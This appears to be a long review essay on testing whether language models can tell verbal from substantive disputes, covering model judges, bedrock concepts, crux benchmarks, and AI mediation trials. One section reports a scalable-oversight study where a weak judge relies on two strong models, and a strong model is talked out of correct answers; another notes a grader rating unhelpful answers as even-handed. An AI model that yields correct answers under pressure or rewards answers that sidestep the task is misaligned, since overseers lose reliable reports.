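Model judges do well when the texts are short and the standard is loose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used a model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether answers matched. Its accuracy differed from that of a 235-billion-parameter model by only 1.4% on average. The smaller model was usually stricter and rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording. This is a drawback here because a good restatement without the disputed word often has unexpected wording.

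The paper treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as having the same meaning, which is reasonable for marking a quiz answer. But if two historians were arguing about when Poland began, their whole dispute could be over the difference between those phrases.

Comparing a judge's answers with human similarity ratings, another common way to validate a judge, is also too loose. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compared a judge's yes-or-no answers with ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs, each scored from 0 to 5 by three people. "Jonas had no alternative" and "Jonas had no alternative, so he doesn't deserve blame" could fairly receive a high similarity score, but an entailment judge would need to reject the pair. The judge's instructions in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) are closer to what a test of restatements needs, because the judge must check whether two questions carry the same assumptions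 and whether a person could answer both in the same way.

The falsified definitions in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* give some idea of which changes a judge might miss. The researchers had either removed a phrase or swapped words, and they also tested the 4,618 correct originals. The table shows how often three of the six models accepted each kind:

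| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Accepted with a phrase removed | Accepted with words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16% | 6% | 1% |

One original definition said a backup part stays off until a failure occurs "in a primary element". After the researchers removed those last words, GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the definition and put the primary element back in its explanation. A judge that did the same with Omar's claim would read "Jonas had no alternative", fill in the missing part about blame, and approve the restatement.

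GPT-5.2 was good at catching altered definitions largely because it rejected most of the correct ones too. If half the definitions were correct, 67% of those Opus accepted would be correct, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which accepted very few. Tests of a restatement judge should therefore include pairs that match as well as pairs that don't. Judging two sentences side by side should be easier than the task in this study, where the models had no original to compare with.

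The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded evaluation prompts in four ways. People rated the versions as describing the same task, but model judges often gave different verdicts. In *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), models were more likely to call a solvable puzzle contradictory when its statements were about each other's truth than when it stated logically equivalent conditions directly. A designer should therefore run several versions of the entailment prompt and have a person check any restatement that gets different verdicts.

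The judge also shouldn't be given more information about the speakers than it needs. It needs Omar's definition of "free will", but not his nationality or party. Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements and varied what the models were told about the source. According to the University of Zurich, the models agreed much less with the same text when told its author was from China. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75%.

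Letting the model supply the verdicts on test cases instead introduces a different error, because models can misapply concepts they define correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that seven models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time, but still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples when they had the definition right. If a judge made mistakes at that rate, independently for each wording, two sentences with the same meaning would get different verdicts in about 40% of cases. Newer models should do better, but asking Omar is still the best way to get his verdicts.

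### The ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, someone states a view they don't hold, and people try to distinguish that statement from a real supporter's. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 746 American partisans each read 16 statements, some by real Democrats or Republicans and some by people pretending to be Democrats or Republicans. Readers could earn up to $4 for guessing which were real. Members of both parties could pass as members of the other.

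A similar test would show whether a model can state Omar's view in a way that people who share it recognise, but it would be less useful for checking a particular restatement. Every reader could accept a typical argument against free will as genuine even if it isn't what Omar said, especially if he holds an unusual version of the view. The writers and judges would also have to avoid the term "free will", or the test would only show that the model knows the usual slogans.

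Developers have adopted the idea as a goal. Fortune (2025) reports that, under its standing instructions, Claude should be able to pass the test when a user asks it to explain opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated evaluation of six models for even-handedness, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

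These scores are weak evidence of whether people who hold a view would accept the models' account of it. The evaluation compares a model's answers to paired prompts from opposite political sides, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is one of the six models tested. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a second grader, GPT-5, sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. A model could also misstate both sides equally badly and still be rated even-handed.

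People's verdicts are also biased. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and their beliefs about who wrote a justification affected how much they agreed with it. Omar should therefore see a model's restatement mixed with some written by people, without being told who wrote each one.

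### When the vocabulary runs out

Sometimes no good restatement exists. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers bar that word, they can't state any disagreement about someone's height, but they may still have one. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion.

English has far more words, but Chalmers thinks the same thing happens with a few basic concepts. Suppose two philosophers agree about an act's motives and consequences but disagree about whether it is right. Without "right", they can argue about whether people ought to do it. Without "ought", they can try "should" or "duty", which are no more basic. Chalmers considers their dispute substantive, not verbal. He calls a substantive dispute that nobody can explain in more basic terms a bedrock dispute, and the concept behind it a bedrock concept.

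Consciousness is another of his candidates. Two people might agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do, and still disagree about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. "Car" isn't a candidate, because if two people agree about everything else concerning a vehicle, an argument about whether it is a car is verbal.

Lena and Omar could also reach bedrock. If they bar "blame", "punishment" and "deserve", they may find they disagree about whether anyone ought to make Jonas suffer for what he did. If they then bar all moral words, they might have no way to state their disagreement, even though they still disagree. A model that then called their dispute verbal would be over-diagnosing.

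Charitable interpretation can cause the same error. If one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too, an interpreter who tries to make both right will conclude that the communities mean different things by "conscious". Chalmers replies that if consciousness is a bedrock concept, people can share it and apply it very differently.

The philosophers Chalmers discusses disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett, for instance, holds that once people have settled what a mind does, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) describes a possible list of candidates from linguistics, Anna Wierzbicka's 64 "semantic primes", which are words that supposedly have no simpler definition but can help define all the others. But Chalmers doubts that most concepts have exact definitions,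 and he identifies bedrock concepts by the disputes they cause, so his bedrock concepts needn't match Wierzbicka's primes.

### Bedrock or lack of skill

When a model finds no remaining disagreement, the dispute may be verbal or bedrock, or the model may have missed something. In the squirrel case, each side's claim has a good restatement and the campers accept both. In a bedrock dispute, every restatement either leaves out the disputed claim or uses a word closely related to the removed one. This difference helps distinguish the two, but the parties' protests that the restatements miss the real question don't settle which kind of dispute it is, because people in verbal disputes make the same protest. Chalmers's example is philosophers who agree about two versions of physicalism and still argue about which one is "really" physicalism.

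Chalmers has no foolproof test for bedrock. One successful restatement shows that a concept isn't bedrock in that dispute, but no number of failures shows that it is. How much a failure means depends on the model's skill. Suppose that a share *b* of the substantive disputes in a test have no simpler restatement, and that the model finds a restatement with probability *s* when one exists. If it never accepts a bad one, then after a failure the probability that there was none to find is

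*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

If *b* is 10%, this is 36% for a model that finds 80% of the restatements and 92% for one that finds 99%. A designer can estimate *s*, the share of restatements a model finds, by testing the model on invented disputes whose restatements are known.

The designer can also create vocabulary exhaustion on purpose. Consider the version of Ana and Ben's argument in which she thinks lunch costs four euros and he thinks it costs twelve. If the model may use only "café", "lunch", "cheap" and "expensive", and the test then bars the last two, the model should say that it can't state the disagreement. If the list also includes "costs", "euros" and numbers, the model should say that they disagree about the price. A model that gives up both times lacks skill, and one that produces a disagreement both times made up the first one. This check would show whether to trust the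 model when it says it can't find a disagreement, though not whether "ought" is bedrock.

For real candidates for bedrock, several models and some people should independently try to restate the dispute without the word. If they all end up using "ought", "should" and "duty", that is some evidence for bedrock. But their failures may have a common cause, especially if the models learned from the same texts.

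### A published example to grade

*Verbal disputes about the content of experience* (Speaks, 2023) applies elimination to an argument about perception. When someone looks at a lime, particularists say the content of the experience, meaning what it represents, is that this particular lime is green. Generalists say it is only that something is green. Speaks suspects the two sides merely use "the content of experience" differently. He bars the phrase and introduces two new verbs, one for each side's idea of how an experience relates to its content. He then looks for a claim in the new vocabulary that the sides still dispute.

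The first candidate is accuracy. An experience should be accurate when its content is true. Suppose someone seems to see a lime where there is none, while a matching lime happens to exist far away. The generalist's content is true, since something is green, but the experience clearly isn't accurate. The generalist can answer this apparent counterexample by requiring the content to be true of the person's immediate surroundings. The generalist and the particularist then both judge the experience inaccurate. Speaks calls this a "competing role" failure, because the sides disagree only about how to describe the link between content and accuracy.

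In a harder case, Tom sees a cup reflected in a mirror he hasn't noticed, and a matching cup happens to stand behind the mirror, exactly where he seems to see one. The philosopher Alan Millar calls such an experience accurate, while Matthew Soteriou denies this in a very similar case. Speaks thinks it is accurate in one way and inaccurate in another, and compares the question to whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The verbal dispute has moved from the word "content" to the word "accurate", which Speaks calls a "bump in the rug" failure.

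The last candidate is what the experience feels like. A few particularists would say that seeing one of two indistinguishable limes feels different from seeing the other, because they are different limes. Speaks thinks the ordinary idea of what an experience is like is too vague to settle this, but admits the case for a verbal dispute is weaker here.

Speaks also considers whether "the content of experience" could be bedrock, and argues that no philosophical term of art can be. Philosophers introduced such terms using older words, so a real disagreement should show up in those words too. He is less sure than Chalmers that bedrock disputes are rare, and doubts that any informative criterion could identify them.

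Speaks's analysis does better on some of the four checks than on others. He explains each new verb as the relation that one side calls "has the content", so a strict search would find the barred phrase in his definitions. Chalmers's version of the question rules out even mentioning the word. Speaks can answer that each side knows which content the other would assign to any experience, and so understands both verbs. He gives no sign of having asked the parties to approve the restatements, but he was once a party himself and defended "at great length" the view that the two limes feel different. The test cases are the best part, because the distant lime and the mirror each separate principles that look alike. The result on entailment is less clear, because two of the restated principles about what experiences feel like are the same claim on some theories of properties and incompatible claims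 on others. A judge would have to choose a theory first.

A designer could give a model the original dispute and award marks for proposing accuracy as a candidate, finding the generalist's reply, noticing that "accurate" needs the same treatment, and trying what the experience feels like as another candidate. The model's final label of the dispute as verbal or not should count for little, because Speaks says he has no conclusive argument and leaves other candidates unexplored. If a model found a claim that both sides understood in the same way and still disputed, it should get full marks even though it disagrees with him.

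## Finding the question on which a disagreement turns

Two nurses who disagree about whether a patient's blood pressure has fallen can settle the argument by measuring it again. A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion, and theirs is whether the pressure has fallen.

Cruxes are harder to find when a disagreement depends on dozens of facts, or on events that haven't happened yet. Three studies from 2026 had models look for them in such cases. Two used forecasts and one used exam questions, so they mostly test whether a model can find a crux when the meaning of the words is already clear.

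### Questions that move a prediction market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and prices reflect how likely traders think those events are. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one yes-or-no question that would have an answer within about a month. Another model searched the news for the answer and the time it became public. The researchers then compared the Polymarket question's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after.

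If the price moves from *p* to *p*′, the proposed crux scores

*p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*))

The score is measured in bits and is zero if the price doesn't move. Suppose traders give a candidate a 90% chance of winning, and a scandal cuts it to 50%. The score is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.74 bits. A move from 50% to 60% scores only 0.03 bits.

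A single score is weak evidence of how good a crux was, because it reflects only the answer that came true. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a proposed crux has a 10% chance of being answered "yes". A yes would raise the event's chance to 95%, and a no would lower it to 45%. The crux scores 0.71 bits if the answer is yes and 0.007 bits if it is no. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.08 bits, which is also how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the event on average. Dai and colleagues therefore report average scores for models and don't rank individual cruxes.

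| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | Average change in price, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| Five weaker models | 0.009 to 0.012 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

The random baseline is the score a crux would get on average if its answer arrived at a random hour. Only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin. When the researchers scored cruxes by the fall in uncertainty instead, none did.

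Claude Opus 4.6 covered only about 7% of the distance from the baseline to the hindsight score. Nobody could cover all of it, since the largest price moves include noise and unforeseeable events, but there seems to be plenty of room for improvement.

The cruxes still helped somewhat. Three other models forecast the original questions first without a crux, then with one of Opus's cruxes and the answer to it, and their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Scores also rose with general ability (the correlation was 0.90), so the stronger models released since then would probably do better. This version of the test can't measure them fairly, though, because they may have learned the outcomes in training.

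### What a market price misses

One of the questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. Five models produced cruxes, worded slightly differently, about whether the police would arrest a suspect. When the police announced two arrests on October 25, the price rose from about 24% to about 43%, and these cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. The charges came four days later, after the price had already moved, and this crux scored 0.002 bits.

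DeepSeek's question was at most slightly worse than the others. Anyone who is arrested and charged has been arrested, so someone who had missed the news would learn at least as much from a "yes" to DeepSeek's question as from a "yes" to the others. The score measures how much the answer adds to what traders already know, and that depends heavily on timing.

Unrelated news on the same day can also move prices, and thin trading can make a price a poor guide to what people believe. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. Traders know the deadline in advance, so the price may drift down over the preceding weeks and hardly move on the day.

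A more basic problem for studying disputes is that the score measures changes in the market price rather than in the gap between forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, another gives it 60%, and the market price is the average, 45%. News that raises both forecasts by 15 points moves the price to 60% and scores 0.07 bits, but leaves the forecasters as far apart as before. News that brings both forecasts to 45% would end the disagreement but score zero, because the price doesn't change.

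Dai and colleagues told the models that an ideal crux makes forecasters who disagree more likely to agree, but their score measures how far an answer moves opinion as a whole, not whether it helps those forecasters agree.

### Cruxes that models predict for themselves

A model that forecasts the same event several times gives somewhat different reasons each time. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could predict which questions its forecasts would differ on.

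The researchers used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. Each team had three scouting reports, and GPT-5.4-nano wrote nine forecasts per game, one for each combination of a report on one team and a report on the other. It also read all the reports and predicted the cruxes. The researchers then had it compare every pair of forecasts, 36 pairs per game, and list the factual questions on which the two disagreed.

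To compare the two lists, they counted two differently worded cruxes as the same if the same evidence would settle both. For example, "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" matches "Will world demand for oil have peaked by then?", even though a "yes" to one is a "no" to the other.

They applied this rule at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, two cruxes match only if they address the same point of disagreement. At the middle level, they match if answering one also answers the other. At the broadest level, they match if settling either would end the same dispute. For example, if two forecasters disagree about whether oil demand will grow only because one of them expects electric cars to make up most new car sales, the questions about oil demand and electric car sales are different but match at the broadest level.

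A small model scored how well each pair of cruxes matched, and a program sorted the cruxes into groups. The overlap is the share of groups that contain both predicted cruxes and cruxes from the comparison of forecasts.

### The shuffled baseline

Even two random samples from one list would not overlap completely, so 100% is not the right baseline for the observed overlap of 13%. Suppose there are two predicted cruxes and two found in the forecasts. If two of the four match each other and the others match nothing, they form three groups. Only the group of two can contain both a predicted crux and a found one. If the labels "predicted" and "found" were shuffled among the four cruxes, that group would get one of each two-thirds of the time. The expected overlap is therefore two-thirds of one group out of three, or 22%.

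Reber and colleagues did the same with up to 25 cruxes of each kind, shuffling the labels 1,000 times while leaving the groups alone:

| Level of matching | Basketball overlap | Shuffled | Metaculus overlap | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point of disagreement | 5.6% | 33.4% | 21.9% | 58.0% |
| One answer settles both | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Either would end the dispute | 12.8% | 41.2% | 39.7% | 68.9% |

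The predictions did worse than the shuffle at every level. This means the predicted cruxes tended to match each other, as did the cruxes found in the forecasts, but few matched across the two lists. The result was in the same direction for three open models.

For example, before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ on whether free throws would be decisive, but a crux found in the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. The predictions were often vaguer than the cruxes found in the forecasts, but this explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap narrowed from 25 to 16 points because the shuffled figure fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

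The turnover example also suggests that some of the "missed" cruxes on the comparison list may not have been worth predicting. Two forecasts can differ about the number of turnovers because one scouting report included it and another left it out, and the number may not have affected either forecast. The difference between Mira's revenue figure of 10 million and Tom's of 9 million was irrelevant in the same way. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally and acknowledge that they can't tell which ones would have changed a forecast.

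The matching needs a better check too. The researchers compared it with another model's verdicts on 2,000 pairs, and no person labelled any of them. That model found only 34 matches, 3 of them between the two lists. At the middle level, the grouping kept 98% of the non-matching pairs apart but put only 68% of the matching ones together. If the grouping missed matches more often when one crux was vague and the other specific, part of the gap would be an artefact of the grouping.

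### Why one forecast is not enough

A simpler method is to read one forecast and list the facts it relies on. This did better than predicting the cruxes in advance. But on Metaculus, the cruxes from a single forecast matched those found by comparing the others only about as often as shuffled labels would. In basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% for shuffled labels. The dozen or so cruxes from a single forecast covered 28.6% of those found by comparing the others, while a random set of the same size would have covered 37.8%.

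A single forecast shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on, but not which of them another forecast would contradict. If every forecast assumes that the airline has enough cash, they don't disagree about cash. As the researchers compared more basketball forecasts, the number of cruxes rose from about 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine. In Metaculus, the number seemed to level off at about 5.

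Two people in a dispute have usually given their reasons already, so the study is some evidence that a model should compare what they said rather than guess from the topic. A model asked what people disagree about when they argue over free will could produce a sensible list that had nothing to do with Lena, Omar and the stolen bicycle. A test can check whether a model is guessing from the topic by giving it two transcripts on the same topic with different cruxes.

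### Two models that may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models use cruxes to settle disagreements. Two strong models separately answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 620 questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly. A much weaker model then read the exchange between them and chose the final answer.

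In the debate version, each strong model defended its first answer for five rounds. In the collaborative version, each model read the other's reasoning, listed every conflict, said which model had the stronger argument on each, and then kept its answer or switched. The models stopped when they agreed, or after five rounds. The researchers also tried showing the judge two sets of arguments that the models had written without seeing each other's.

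The table shows how often the final answer was right, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

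Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and questions. Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random. But someone who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better on average by accepting its first answer. For GPT-4o and Claude, even separate arguments worked better than collaboration.

In one example from the paper, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick the right intermediate result. Claude chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and defended it in the debate partly by saying that 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The crux is whether that sum uses all four numbers, and it is easy to see that it uses only three. The debate format still required GPT-4o to keep defending 6, though the judge decided correctly.

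The overall results are weaker evidence about cruxes than the method's name suggests. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer. On the hardest set of questions, Claude's first answer was right 63.6% of the time, but the final answer after it talked to GPT-4o was right only about 38% of the time.

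Jiang and colleagues also didn't score the conflicts that the models listed. A model could name the wrong crux, switch to the right answer for a bad reason, and still get full marks. It would be useful to test a version in which the models may change their answers but aren't told to look for conflicts. Without that comparison, the advantage over debate could come just from letting them switch. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

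In a verbal dispute, agreeing on one answer can be a mistake. Suppose Mira and Tom both know revenue was 10 million, and Tom gives in and says the firm made a profit. They now agree on the sentence, but neither has noticed that they were using different definitions of "profit". The collaborative method only allows keeping or switching an answer, so it would need a third option for saying that both answers are right in different senses.

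### Cruxes about meaning

Suppose two economists expect output to fall slightly for two quarters and unemployment to stay low. One says there will be a recession, because she counts any two quarters of falling output as one. The other says there won't, because he also requires a clear rise in unemployment. They expect the same things to happen and disagree only about which standard to use for "recession".

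Neither forecasting study leaves much room for this crux. Reber and colleagues told the models that each basketball crux must concern an "objective, verifiable fact", and that they could return an empty list if two arguments differed only in framing. Dai and colleagues required the models to define every term in their questions. A model could still have asked how most economists use "recession", which is arguably a question of fact, but not which standard the two sides should adopt. These rules make sense for forecasting, where a vague question is useless, but they mean that neither study can show whether a model would notice that a disagreement depends on what a word means. Jiang and colleagues did count "conceptual disagreement" as a conflict, but they used exam questions, which are meant to have one right answer however the reader defines the words.

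A test that admits cruxes about meaning could reuse invented disputes, because the designer can calculate the cruxes. Take a question that the parties answer differently, give one party the other's answer, and see whether that party's verdict changes. The table does this for Mira, who says the firm made a profit if revenue was above 8 million, and Tom, who says so only above 11 million:

| Beliefs about revenue, in millions | Label | "What was the revenue?" | "Do interest and tax count?" |
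|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 10 | Verbal | Not a crux | Crux for both |
| Mira believes 10, Tom 9 | Verbal | Not a crux | Crux for both |
| Mira believes 10, Tom 7 | Partly verbal | Crux for Mira | Crux for Mira |
| Mira believes 12, Tom 10 | Partly verbal | Crux for Tom | Crux for Tom |
| Mira believes 12, Tom 7 | Substantive | Crux for both | Not a crux |

Mira believes the figure is 10 and Tom believes it is 7. If a model answers "check the accounts", that check could change Mira's mind but might not change Tom's, because he would deny there was a profit even at 10.

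The model should get credit only if it names every crux and nothing else. A model that always named the meaning of "profit" as the crux would then get the two verbal disputes right and the other three wrong. A model that always named both questions would get only the partly verbal disputes right.

The prompt also matters, because "What would they have to settle in order to agree?" doesn't specify whether the crux should be factual or verbal. The designer could rerun the same disputes with a prompt that allows only factual cruxes. The correct response to the two verbal disputes would then be an empty list, and a model that names a fact has either invented a disagreement or picked an irrelevant one.

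Graders would also need a wider matching rule, because evidence can't settle which standard two people should use. They could count two cruxes about meaning as the same if one decision about the word would settle both. "Do interest and tax count?" would then match "Is profit what the firm keeps after paying the bank and the tax office?" but not "How do accountants use the word 'profit'?", because a textbook could answer that last question and Mira and Tom might still disagree about which figure should decide the staff bonus.

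Even the original rule fails if a crux contains the disputed word. For example, whether "Is lunch at the café cheap?" matches "Does lunch cost less than eight euros?" depends on what "cheap" means. A menu price of six euros confirms both for Ana, but for Ben, who calls lunch cheap only below five euros, it confirms the second and refutes the first. Cruxes about facts should therefore avoid the disputed word, as restatements do.

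Finally, the answer key should record whether each crux is about a fact or about a word. Under Chalmers's method, a question that bears on a dispute only through the meaning of a word doesn't count as a remaining disagreement. "Which standard for 'recession' should we use?" is the right crux for the two economists, but a model would be wrong to call their dispute substantive because it had found a crux. If the economists have to agree on a standard for a report they are writing, the model should add that they still have to choose one.

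## Trials in which models help people find what they disagree about

A test with an answer key shows whether a model's diagnosis is correct, but not whether it helps the people arguing. Liu and colleagues tried their question method in 18 working meetings with 43 participants.

### Eighteen working meetings

The participants already worked together, mostly on research in machine learning, medical AI or software engineering. Their meetings lasted between 9 and 90 minutes. Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and IoA-Prober-8B, the model trained for the task, each read the transcripts, this time without profiles of the participants, and wrote a set of multiple-choice questions for each meeting. Participants answered all three sets alone, without knowing which model had written which. They then saw which questions had split the group and marked each split as a real hidden disagreement or as invalid, for instance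 because they had already discussed the point or the options didn't describe different positions.

The trained model found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting and GPT-5.4 found 1.89. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.28 to 1.67, so the trained model is very probably better, but it's unclear by how much. These counts use a generous rule, under which a split is real if at least one participant says so. The table shows the counts per meeting under stricter rules too:

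| Who has to call the split real | IoA-Prober-8B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| A majority | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Everyone | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The trained model leads under every rule. Liu and colleagues defend the generous rule on the grounds that sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the disagreement. That is reasonable, but when one person says a disagreement was real and a colleague says the group had already settled it, they disagree about what happened in the meeting, and the study had nobody to decide who was right.

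Nobody knows how many hidden disagreements the meetings contained, so the researchers could only measure each model's recall against the disagreements that the three models found between them (*pooled* recall). GPT-5.4 merged the 116 confirmed items from all three models into 87 distinct disagreements. The trained model had found 46 of these (52.9%), GPT-5.4 33 and Qwen3-8B 27. If there were disagreements that no model asked about, the true recall is lower for every model.

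There were probably many disagreements that none of the three models found. The three figures add up to 106, so at least 68 of the 87 disagreements appeared in only one model's questions. The formula that Marti and colleagues used to estimate unseen concepts, with each model treated as one sample, suggests that all three models missed at least 80 more. The trained model's recall would then be about 27%. The estimate of 80 is crude, and it would be too high if GPT-5.4 failed to merge items that were really the same.

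Of the 116 confirmed items, 21 (18.1%) were definitional disagreements, 37 were about the standard for meeting a shared goal, and 24 were about how to carry out a plan. These shares depend on the topics of the models' questions, so they don't measure how common each kind of misunderstanding is among colleagues.

The study measured whether people recognised a difference once they saw it and whether they were satisfied. Of the 43 participants, 27 voted for the trained model's questions as the best set. The study didn't test whether participants understood each other better afterwards, which would have required asking each of them, some time later, what the others had meant.

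### The Habermas Machine and its successors

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment with a model as mediator, a test of Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" on 5,734 people. Members of a group wrote down their opinions on a political or social question. One model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

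*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the system's statements as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but people who only shared their opinions with each other did not become less divided.

These measures track agreement and satisfaction, but they don't establish that a group resolved a verbal dispute. Suppose Nadia and Piotr argue about housing and then both endorse the statement "New flats in the city should be affordable." Nadia means that a nurse should be able to pay the rent. Piotr means that the flats should cost a little less than others nearby, which is still far more than a nurse can pay. They would count as less divided, and both might call the statement clear, because each has only one meaning in mind.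 But they still disagree about how much the flats should cost, and the shared wording hides it. Searching for statements everyone will endorse may favour vague words, though we can't tell from the published ratings whether that happened with this system.

A model can correctly diagnose a dispute without bringing the two people's opinions closer together. If they learn that the dispute is verbal, neither has to change any belief about the world, and if they learn that it is substantive, they may disagree as strongly as before but know what to check. Scoring the model by how far opinions converge would give it no credit in either case.

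The system's critique round is still worth copying. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that revised statements won more approval, even after accounting for the extra time people had spent on them. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. People who receive a model's diagnosis of their dispute should have a similar chance to say what it leaves out.

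Later work has mostly tried to involve more people or questioned whether consensus is the right goal. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for participants, so that they don't have to read, write and come back themselves. This saves time, but if two representatives agree on a sentence, the people they represent have had even less chance to discover that they read it differently. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, so a trial that recruits only volunteers could overstate how well it works.

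### Cross-cultural conflicts

*CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,661 dialogues in which two simulated people from different countries clash over a value and a mediator steps in. GPT-4o mini wrote the conversations, the mediator's remarks and the labels used to build the benchmark.

In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore have conflicting ideas of a "good neighbour". The mediator points out that both want a positive living environment, and the conversation becomes friendlier, but the mediator doesn't tell them what they disagree about. Suppose Ryan calls people good neighbours if they often drop in, and Mia if they leave others in peace. To diagnose the dispute, the mediator would have to state both standards and then ask whether Ryan and Mia also disagree about how neighbours ought to behave. They may well disagree about that, and their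 shared wish for a positive living environment wouldn't settle whether neighbours should often drop in.

The benchmark scores attitudes to cultural difference. A model judge places each remark on a six-stage scale, from denying any difference to adopting several cultural perspectives as one's own. The main score is how many stages a speaker is above their starting point, averaged over the rest of the conversation. Someone who moves up two stages halfway through would score about 1. The six models tested, all now old, scored between 0.68 and 1.44 without special guidance, compared with an average of 1.64 for the benchmark's own mediations.

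This score is closer to a measure of agreeableness than of understanding. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding conflict. The score is also only loosely tied to resolving conflict. When a model had to choose when to speak, it often did so before the conflict had begun, and the simulation then continued without the instruction that would have started it. These mistimed remarks scored higher than well-timed ones, with averages of 0.99 and 0.66 for Gemma-2-9B.

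### Double crux

People have also tried to find the source of their disagreements without a model. One method is double crux, an exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. Only one believes there are crocodiles in it. Each would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so whether there are crocodiles is a crux for both.

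*Double Crux* counts finding such a question as a victory even before anyone answers it, because the two people now agree about what their dispute depends on. This measures understanding, which is a better goal for a diagnosis than agreement. Searching for such a question can also help people recognise a verbal dispute. If both people accept that a lake is clean and has no crocodiles or currents, but still argue about whether it is "safe", they will find no fact that would change either mind. They may be using different standards for the word, though they may also have missed a fact.

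### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time for this kind of search. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated online, summarised each other's views in video calls, and helped produce about 250 possible cruxes.

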